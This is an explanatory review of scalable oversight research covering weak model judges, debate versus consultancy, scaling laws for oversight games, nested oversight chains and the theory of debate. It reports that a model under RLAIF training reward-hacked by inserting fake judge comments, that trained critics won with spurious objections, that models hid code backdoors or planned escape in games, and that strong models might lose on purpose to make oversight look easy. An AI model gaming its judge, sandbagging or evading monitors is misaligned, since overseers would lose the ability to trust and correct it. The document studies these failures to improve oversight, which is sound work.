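A laboratory could also change a feature of the report that all the methods might rely on but that doesn't affect whether the report is correct. For example, it could rewrite the report in a hesitant style and resubmit it to every method. If several methods switch from accepting to rejecting it, they were responding to the confident tone, and their earlier agreement deserves less weight. This test requires no ground truth, but it can only check for influences that somebody has thought of.

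## Can experiments with models alone stand in for human oversight?

Measuring how often an overseer fails takes hundreds of wrong reports, and human judges are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often test oversight without people, using a version of sandwiching in which a weak model replaces the non-expert human judge. A stronger model acts as the system under supervision, and the experimenter has an answer key that neither model sees.

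For the research agent, a laboratory might collect 1,000 hard problems with known answers and have a strong model write a solution to each. A much weaker model would judge the solutions, accepting or rejecting each with whatever help the oversight procedure provides. Comparing its verdicts with the known answers would give its detection rate and false-alarm rate on these surrogate tasks. Those rates are less clear evidence of how well people would judge the agent's real report.

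### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues used this design to study weak-to-strong supervision and introduced a measure that later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), has adopted. The measure compares the weak supervisor's score with two scores for the strong model, one after training on the supervisor's labels and the other, called the ceiling, after training on correct labels.

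performance gap recovered = (supervised score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%, the model trained on weak labels recovers 12 of 20 points, or 60% of the gap. A result of 0% means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

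Burns and colleagues found that the strong model recovered about half the gap on language tasks, but less on some other tasks. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, it usually recovered only about 10%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, and larger students recovered less of the gap than smaller ones.

Nobody can calculate this measure for the research agent's report, because the ceiling needs correct labels. An answer key can also influence the result less obviously. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues could recover 15 percentage points more of the gap by stopping training when accuracy on the key peaked. They call this cheating, because a laboratory without the key would not know when to stop.

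### Hidden information and lesser ability

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and any quotations that a tool had matched to the text. The main comparison was consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. That answer is wrong half the time. They ran the experiment with both model and human judges, so it is one of the few direct tests of whether model judges can replace human ones.

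| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The model judges gave the right ranking, and debate added 28 points for both groups. But consultancy added 6 points for models and 18 for people. A researcher who had only the model results would have put debate's advantage over consultancy at 22 points, when for people it was 10. That comparison matters in practice because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

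Khan and colleagues' judges could not see the story but were otherwise as capable as the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge saw everything but was a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped when the judge could not see the source article, but otherwise it helped little or not at all.

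The research agent's report is more like the tasks with no hidden text. The judge can read every page but has difficulty understanding them. Success in experiments with hidden text is therefore weak evidence that debate would help with the report.

### Does honesty pay?

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues against measuring oversight by the judge's accuracy. A judge that believes whatever answer the strong model chooses would be right whenever the model is, without overseeing anything. In a quick test on grade-school mathematics, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so such a judge would be more than 90% accurate.

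They propose measuring how much an agent gains by telling the truth. Researchers run the procedure twice on each question, telling the agent to argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. Write *p*(T) and *p*(F) for the probability that the judge gives to the agent's answer in each run. Then

agent score difference = log *p*(T) − log *p*(F)

If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything scores zero, because both probabilities are 1.

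The agent score difference is closely related to the precision of acceptance. If the judge accepts or rejects answers instead of giving probabilities, we can replace *p*(T) and *p*(F) with the shares of true and false answers it accepts, 1 − *f* and 1 − *d*. The score difference is then the logarithm of (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), the factor by which an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct.

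Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as the agents. They used squared errors instead of logarithms, which makes the score twice the difference between the two probabilities. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, depending on its format, and the judge alone scored 1.24. Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37, so talking to a consultant made this judge much worse at telling truth from falsehood. The consultants had a different prompt from the debaters, which may explain part of the gap.

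In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people became more accurate after talking to a consultant. The tasks differed, but this result is a reason not to assume that people are as easy to manipulate as a small model.

### When does a critic help a weak judge?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate that is closer to reviewing a report. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. Another copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than consultancy with assigned answers because the proposer never has to defend an answer it did not choose.

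The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly. The table shows how many points the critic added, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column, based on a review of transcripts, shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

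| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
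| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the wrong solutions, and their false-alarm rate stayed roughly the same. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings.

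Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairings where debate helped. Replacing the critic with a second proposer did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems.

The critic's contribution depended heavily on the judge. It fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 when Elasky and colleagues gave the transcripts from the first pairing to a judge as large as the debaters, because the stronger judge needed less help. With the original judge, it fell to 7.3 after they removed instructions to be sceptical and to work through an example. They consider 7.3 the more robust estimate.

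### What happens when the system trains against its judge?

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models to win, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model learns to produce answers that an AI judge rewards. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

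They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. In the baseline, the judge received only the solution. In debate, they also trained the same model to act as a critic, with a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. A third version, which served as the ceiling, replaced the judge with an automatic check of the final answer.

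In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and it did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With debate, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
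|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Automatic answer check (ceiling) | 77.3% |

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The 45% isn't comparable with Burns and colleagues' figures, because it is measured from the baseline's score and theirs are measured from the weak supervisor's. The weak supervisor here is the judge model, which solved 66.7% of the problems itself. Measured from that score, debate recovered about three quarters of the gap, and even training without a critic recovered more than half. The 45% also depends on a difference of only two points and on a ceiling from a single training run.

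Debate's more important advantage is that its accuracy lasted as training continued. With the baseline, a laboratory without an answer key could easily train past the peak in accuracy, mistaking the rising reward for progress.

Debate needed careful adjustment to achieve this. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 50–150 words. Even then, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems and rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that training on debate will produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

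#### Where the two experiments disagree

Elasky and colleagues' critics improved verdicts without any training, and when they made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions. In preliminary runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than the baseline, possibly because a solver in training can learn to get past a critic that never changes.

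The experiments also differ on weak judges. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit with their two smallest judges, which often stopped checking once a critic had spoken. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. Debate still helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further, although it had made no difference with the standard judge. Cutting short a capable model's reasoning may have different effects from using a smaller model. If so, describing a judge as "weaker" is too vague to predict results.

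Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on work by models that had not adapted to the judge, which is the most important difference for validation. The baseline in the training experiment shows how quickly such a measurement can go out of date. If developers reward the research agent for reports that the overseer accepts, they need to measure the overseer's detection rate again on reports from the trained agent.

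### Can a model judge replace a person?

Researchers can run far more trials with models than with people. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about five million model calls, while Khan and colleagues needed over a thousand hours of people's time to collect 6,476 human judgments. Researchers can also change one part of the experiment at a time. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge while keeping every word of the debates the same, and they could choose how much weaker than the debaters the judge was, which nobody can do with a human judge.

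But the judge's mistakes may be specific to models. Khan and colleagues had to correct for model judges that favoured longer arguments or were swayed by the debaters' order. The 150-word limit in the training experiment likewise addresses a weakness for long critiques. People may not share that weakness, and they may need a longer explanation to understand a subtle error. A procedure tuned on model judges could therefore protect against the wrong mistakes when people are the judges.

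Burns and colleagues worry that a small model's mistakes are unusually hard for a stronger model to copy. In their experiments, larger student models agreed less often with their supervisor's errors. Future systems will have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting people's mistaken beliefs. If so, they could learn to reproduce human errors much more easily, and results from experiments with model supervisors would be too optimistic.

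The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Researchers use problems that people have already solved, and the models have probably seen similar ones, with solutions, in training. Burns and colleagues suspect that this makes a strong model's abilities easier to bring out than knowledge no one has written down. Using solved problems also limits experiments to tasks with clear answers, unlike judging the research agent's claim that one line of research is "the most promising".

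Kenton, Janzer and colleagues partly defend experiments with models alone, arguing that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. A model judge would then be the actual overseer, not a stand-in for a person. The concern about human mistakes would matter less, although someone would still have to decide whether to trust the model judge, and the concern about solved problems would remain.

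#### Evidence for and against the substitution

Researchers can test whether results with model judges carry over to human judges. The test is most convincing if they write down their predictions of the human results beforehand.

| Test | Supports using model judges | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| People and models judge the same debates | They miss mostly the same false answers, and each procedure helps them by a similar amount | They fall for different arguments, or a different procedure works best |
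| Children supervise a strong model, as Burns and colleagues suggest | The model recovers about as much of the gap as with an equally accurate small model | The model copies the children's mistakes much more often |
| People judge solutions from a model trained to persuade a model judge | Their detection rate falls by about as much as the model judge's | They see through the tricks that fool the model judge, or miss errors that it catches |
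| Researchers use Elasky and colleagues' two conditions to predict which people a critic will help | The predictions are right for new people and tasks | People benefit when the conditions fail, or don't when they hold |

Khan and colleagues' results are mixed evidence on the first test. The procedures ranked in the same order for people and models, but consultancy helped people three times as much as it helped models.

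All four tests need problems with known answers, so even if they succeeded, a laboratory would need a separate reason to expect the same performance on the research agent's report.

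## Can measured performance be extrapolated to larger capability gaps?

The experiments with model judges measured oversight at one or a few capability gaps. A capability gap is how much more capable the overseen system is than its overseer on a stated measure. A laboratory could repeat such an experiment at many gaps, using problems with known answers, and fit a curve to the success rates. It could then extrapolate the curve to the gap between its overseer and the research agent, where it has no known answers. Success rates need not fall as the gap grows (peer prediction separated honest from deceptive answers better at larger gaps), but the laboratory would be assuming that the curve holds where it has no data.

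### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured such curves. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a system that tries to get past it, called Houdini. They rate both sides with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / [1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) / 400)]

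The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%, and one rated 800 points below wins 1 in 101.

Each model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues also had the models play each other in four games, and used the results to rate each model separately as Guard and as Houdini in each game. The last column of the table shows their estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the two models' general ratings are 400 points apart.

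| Game | What happens | Effect of a higher general rating | Success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers (Guards) try to vote out a secret enemy among them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides and a Guard picks the winner | Guards improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard looks for it | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
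| Wargames | An AI at a fictional company plans its escape and a Guard tries to stop it | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses is right half the time.

Engels and colleagues relate the two kinds of rating with a straight line that has a plateau at each end. A model below some general rating can't play the game at all, so a slightly higher general rating doesn't improve its game rating. Above that point the game rating rises steadily until the model plays as well as possible. They saw all three stages in a simple counting game, where players take turns to advance a count by one to four and whoever reaches 21 wins. For the oversight games, they added a plateau only where it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

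The success rates in the table are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no Guard faced a Houdini more than 274 points above it. To estimate success at a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues assumed that the lines continue without reaching a plateau. In a post about the work, they say success falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, nearly four times the largest gap they observed.

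### Choosing the number of steps

The success rates also depend on using the best available chain of overseers. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Adding steps makes each capability gap smaller, but every step must succeed, so it also adds chances to fail.

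Suppose both game ratings rise by one point for each point of general rating. Write *g* for the total gap, *n* for the number of steps and *D* for Houdini's advantage over a Guard with the same general rating, which is negative if the Guard has the advantage. The chain succeeds with probability

{1 / [1 + 10^((*D* + *g*/*n*) / 400)]}ⁿ

The best number of steps is the *n* that maximizes this value. For example, the total gap could be 800 points in a game that favours the Guard by 400.

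| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work best here, though the chain still fails two times in three. If the game favours neither side, splitting the gap lowers the success rate from 1.0% with one step to 0.8% with two. A chain therefore helps only if catching a flaw is easier than hiding one from an equally able overseer.

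*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives some support for this in difficult mathematics. Three models graded each step of their own solutions, and the share of steps they graded correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. But for a model that marked every step as correct, the two shares would have been equal, so the result shows only that the models graded better than they would have by accepting every step.

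The formula also treats each step as a single game. If a model submits 100 hidden flaws to a Guard that has a 76% chance of catching each one, the Guard will almost certainly catch at least one but will miss about 24. Real oversight could be easier or harder than the game, depending on whether one detection is enough to stop the model and how much damage one missed flaw can do.

### Two curves through the same data

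Suppose a laboratory has measured an overseer's detection rate at capability gaps of up to 300 points and is considering two curves for Houdini's lead over the Guard in game rating. If *g* is the capability gap, the lead is *g* − 700 on curve A and 0.7*g* + *g*²/1000 − 695 on curve B.

| Capability gap | Detection rate on curve A | Detection rate on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 96.9% | 97.2% |
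| 200 | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| 300 (last measurement) | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| 600 | 64% | 38% |
| 800 | 36% | 5% |

With 500 wrong reports at each gap, a measured rate near 95% is uncertain by about two points either way, so the laboratory couldn't tell these curves apart. The overseen system could also reach a plateau just after the last measurement, which would give a third curve where the detection rate stays at 91% however large the gap becomes. All three curves fit the data, but their predicted detection rates at a gap of 800 points range from 5% to 91%.

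The same ambiguity arises with real models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted both a simple S-shaped curve and a more flexible one to leading models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two curves were largely similar, which is a good reason to use the simple one within the range of the data but doesn't show which to use beyond that range.

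Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, gives a reason to expect trends to bend for the worse. He assumes that the effort needed to hold each kind of risk below a fixed level rises as some power of model size *N*. The risk whose required effort grows fastest may contribute little to the total at first and dominate it later. For example, if the total effort is 9*N*^0.5 + *N*^1.5, it equals 10 at *N* = 1 and is growing there roughly as *N*^0.6. Extrapolating at that rate gives about 160 at *N* = 100, but the true figure is 1,090.

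In Canale's measurements of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computation needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew with parameter count *N* as *N*^0.48 overall, but faster among the larger models. This measures computation rather than oversight success, but an overseer's miss rate could also rise faster as models grow if one rare kind of error becomes harder to catch much more quickly than the rest.

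### Where the line might bend

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what makes checking succeed by having 15 models solve problems with known answers and judge one another's solutions. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were steadily better at checking. On easy problems, solving ability made little difference to checking, and on hard ones there was a threshold instead of a steady trend. A laboratory that fitted a line to results on medium problems could therefore be badly wrong about how well a model would check the research agent's report.

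Stronger models' mistakes were also harder to detect. As the solver improved, checkers rejected a much smaller share of its wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of its correct ones.

Backdoor Code seems to point the other way. Stronger Houdinis wrote working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection. Weaker Houdinis often failed to produce one, which counted as a win for the Guard. Much of Houdini's improvement in this game therefore came from learning to write a backdoor that works, and that improvement stops once every model can do it. The line could then flatten, or it could keep rising if still stronger models learn to write subtler backdoors. The game also seems to score Guards only on programs that contain a backdoor. If so, its success rate ignores false alarms.

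### More able at what?

Engels and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena ratings as a reasonable but imperfect measure of general ability. Several newer results suggest that general ability poorly predicts how well a model oversees others. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine models acting as safety monitors scored 30 to 49 points below the best possible accuracy on the task. The shortfall had no detectable relation to general capability, and several leading models were among the worst because they gave the same verdict regardless of the input. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relation. But the models were almost perfect once they were told what to compare, so the shortfall depended more on instructions than on ability.

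*ReplayRCA* (2026) measured how much AI supervisors improved other agents' results by intervening while those agents worked. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash led with a net gain of 29.1 points, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, was statistically tied with it at 27.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was at least six points behind the leaders. The two leaders also wrote the most reasoning at each checkpoint, about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (word fragments) compared with Sol's 1,000. Plotting these results against general ability would therefore miss the effect of how long each supervisor thinks.

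People are even harder to place on the scale because they have no Chatbot Arena ratings. The Guards in all four games were models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports in its title a difference between humans and weaker models that would matter for any curve about debate. A laboratory would need separate measurements with human judges before using such a curve to predict how well people oversee the research agent.

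#### Ratings depend on who plays

Elo ratings have no fixed zero and describe a player only relative to the pool it played in. They also reduce each player to one number, which can hide large differences. Suppose Guard X catches 90% of Houdini A's backdoors and 10% of Houdini B's, while Guard Y does the reverse. If each Guard plays each Houdini equally often, all four players get the same rating, and the Elo formula gives every Guard a 50% chance against every Houdini, which is wrong by 40 percentage points for every pair. Adding another Houdini like A to the pool would raise X's rating and lower Y's, although neither Guard had changed.

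The research agent would be a new player and might hide flaws in a new way. A Guard's rating against older Houdinis predicts its results against the agent only if the Guards that did well against those Houdinis also do well against the agent.

### Errors that travel along a chain

Engels and colleagues multiply the success rates of the steps, which assumes that the steps are independent. They acknowledge that dependence could make errors compound or cancel. Correlation can raise the chain's success rate. If the four steps in the earlier example always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 76% of the time instead of 33%.

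Partial failures create a more worrying kind of dependence. Suppose the first overseer approves a model that behaves well in the test but has a blind spot for one type of proof. The laboratory counts this as a success and makes the model the next overseer. If the blind spot lowers its success rate from 76% to 50%, the chain is weaker than the separate measurements suggested. The next model may also learn the same blind spot from its overseer's feedback.

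*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge in a chain sees only what the previous one passes on, later judges can't distinguish anything the earlier ones couldn't. For example, if a research agent's overseer passes on only its verdict on a report, the people above it get no new evidence about the report and may have no way to notice an error the overseer missed. The proof does not apply to judges who can ask their own questions or run the agent's code, so a laboratory should let its judges do these things.

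### Small steps with a fresh measurement at each

The best argument for extrapolation is that it can be done in small steps. At a gap of 350 points, just beyond the last measurement, curve A gives a detection rate of 88% and curve B gives 87%. If curve B is correct, a laboratory that moves only that far, measures again and refits the curve will find this out long before the gap reaches 800. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a similar plan for speeding up a trusted AI system to twice, then five times and eventually 100 times its original speed, with developers renewing their safety argument at each stage.

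This plan needs capability to grow without large jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes roughly this, and argues that gradual growth lets developers test their methods repeatedly and discover mistaken assumptions as capability improves. But the paper assumes progress is smooth relative to computation, data and research effort, not calendar time. If AI speeds up research, each step could still be small, but the steps could come faster than experts can grade the results.

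Crossing a large capability gap in small steps also requires each step to be very reliable. For a chain of ten independent steps to succeed 95% of the time, each must succeed about 99.5% of the time. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes around 600 trials of each step without a failure, or 6,000 trials altogether.

Oversight can get harder even when the capability gap stays the same. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis' game ratings rose faster with general rating than Guards' did. For example, if a Guard gains one point of game rating for each point of general rating, a Houdini gains 1.5, and the Houdini's game rating starts 200 points lower, then a Guard at the bottom of the general scale wins 57% of games against a Houdini 100 points above it. When both have general ratings 800 points higher, the gap is still 100 points, but the Guard wins only 12%. A laboratory that has tested many small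 gaps therefore still has to extrapolate to higher levels of ability.

#### The first step without an answer key

Suppose people oversee model A, A oversees model B, and B oversees the research agent, with 100 points between neighbouring models. Given enough time, experts can check everything A and B produce, but they can't check the agent's report. B's oversight of the agent is therefore the first step that can't be scored against ground truth, even though the gap is the same as in the step before. Making the steps smaller does not postpone this problem, because it arises when the work itself goes beyond what experts can check.

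Some parts of the work lose their answer key sooner than others. A claim that one line of research is "the most promising" may have no agreed answer even for model A. Experts can probably check how a long report combines its simulations and proofs at first, but not at later steps. Faithfully formalised claims can keep their answer key at every step, because Lean checks the proofs.

The laboratory could still test B's oversight of the agent on easier problems with known answers, but the agent may rarely get those wrong. If it errs on 1% of them, collecting 300 wrong answers takes about 30,000 problems. Planting errors would take less work, but *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the test must use the overseen system's own mistakes. Even then, the agent's mistakes on easy problems may differ from its mistakes on hard ones.

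### Have the curves held up?

Nobody appears to have tested the 2025 curves on newer, stronger models. Canale's October 2026 literature review cites only Engels and colleagues on how oversight success varies with the capability gap. *ReplayRCA* and *The Oversight Gap* cover newer supervisors, but neither fits a curve relating success to the gap.

The test would be fairly easy, since Engels and colleagues have published their code and models play all the parts. Researchers could record the old curves' predictions for today's models and then run the games. If the predictions were wrong at a gap of 400 points, researchers would have little reason to trust the curves at 1,000. Accurate predictions would be evidence for using the curves on similar games. That evidence would be stronger if other plausible curves gave similar answers at the larger gap and if success at a given gap stayed the same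 as both players became more capable. It would be weaker evidence about overseeing a research report, which differs from a game of Mafia in more than difficulty.

Even a curve that fits the data perfectly could fail to extrapolate to larger capability gaps if the models were not trying to win. Engels and colleagues told models to deceive the Guard but could not train them to do it. *Safety Cases* warns that more capable models may deliberately interfere with experiments on how they generalise. A strong model that lost to weak Guards on purpose would make oversight look easier than it is.

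## What do the mathematical guarantees for debate certify?

A theorem holds at any capability gap where its assumptions are true, whereas a curve fitted at small gaps may fail at larger ones. Several theorems about debate show that, if two AI debaters play as well as possible, a weak judge reaches the same verdict as a computation far too long for the judge to carry out. When that computation uses human judgments, as the process M does, the theorems guarantee only that the verdict matches the result computed from those judgments, not that it is true.

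How much this helps with the research agent's report depends on four assumptions. The human judgments must be accurate, the argument must break into parts people can judge, small errors in the parts must barely affect the conclusion, and the debaters must play well.

### How can a weak judge decide hard questions?

Complexity classes group problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Most computer scientists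 believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, *H*. If *H* answers a question *q* alone, it can settle only problems in P. If one debater, Alice, can offer a supporting statement *x*, it can settle problems in NP. If her opponent, Bob, can then reply with *y*, Alice needs a statement that survives every reply:

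there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate lets the judge decide any problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve all such problems. They hope, by analogy, that the debaters' abilities, rather than the judge's, will limit what debate can do.

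### Following one debate

One example is counting prime numbers, which also works on a small scale. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are really 18. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob challenges |
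|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 49 |

The judge only has to check whether Alice's numbers add up and whether 49 is prime. Alice loses because 49 is 7 × 7. Since her total was wrong, at least one half had to be wrong at every step, and Bob could always challenge that half. If she had claimed 18 and split it correctly, every challenge would have ended at a number she was right about.

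The debate follows one path through a tree with 64 leaves. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the tree would have more than 10³⁰ leaves, but the path would have only 100 steps. The same method could settle a dispute about a simulation in the research agent's report. Provided the simulation used no random numbers, the debaters could narrow a disagreement about a billion-step run to a single step by halving the disputed range 30 times.

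Bob's task is much harder than the judge's. To pick the half with the wrong count each time, he has to know how many primes each range contains. He can do this because the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Debaters with limited time

Real debaters have computational limits. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for rules under which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of work, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means both the honest debater and the judge work efficiently, with the judge doing much less work than the debater.

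The theorems also model human judgment as an oracle, a source that answers any small question in a single step, such as whether one sentence of a contract says what the client wants. They treat this human-judgment oracle as a black box, so they assume nothing about how people arrive at their answers. During training, the debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, while the judge asks real people.

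In a simple version of the procedure, Alice writes out her whole argument, including the answer she expects people to give at each point. Bob then identifies a step he disputes, and the judge asks people about that step only. For a computation with *T* steps and *S* units of memory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the debaters' work need grow only as *T* log *T* and the judge's as *S* log *T*. The number of questions to the oracle, which represents the people the judge asks, stays constant.

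Suppose an argument splits each claim into ten subclaims and is six levels deep, so it rests on a million small judgments. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that doubly-efficient debate could, in the simplest case, settle such an argument with a single question to the oracle. But the debaters would still have to work through all million judgments, which is infeasible for most arguments of this kind.

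#### Answers that vary

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their results to an oracle whose answers are partly random. They checked the main theorem for this case in Lean. The honest debater only has to win more than half the time, by a fixed margin, because the judge can repeat the debate and take the majority result. If the debates are independent, the majority result is more reliable than a single one, as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

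When answers are random, it matters how much the conclusion depends on each one. Suppose people call a step sound 50% of the time, but Alice says 60%. By ordinary statistics, the judge needs about 200 answers to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. If Alice says 51%, the judge needs about 20,000. So a small number of questions is enough only if differences too small to notice can't change the conclusion.

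Two further limits apply. First, Alice has to write an argument so complete that people could in principle judge all of it, which for a large program means explaining why every piece of code works. Second, no person judges anything after training. The developers trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so an overseer built this way would accept the research agent's report whenever Bob raised no objection.

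### Obfuscated arguments

Alice would not have to write out her whole argument if the debate expanded only the disputed part, as in the prime-counting example. But then Bob has to know where the flaw is, and Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that he may not. In their experiments, people debated what *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes as mainly simple but counterintuitive physics problems. Obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to locate, arose there without anyone planning them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore consider them a likely result of training as well as a theoretical problem.

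Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 1,000 subclaims. One subclaim is false, but neither debater can feasibly find it. Bob knows the main claim is false, so he knows there is a flaw somewhere. If he challenges a subclaim at random, he has a 0.1% chance of choosing the false one. Otherwise the judge examines a true subclaim, finds nothing wrong and sides with Alice. It would take about 3,000 independent debates to have a 95% chance of exposing the flaw at least once.

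The judge can't simply take Bob's word that there is a flaw, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about 1,000 true subclaims.

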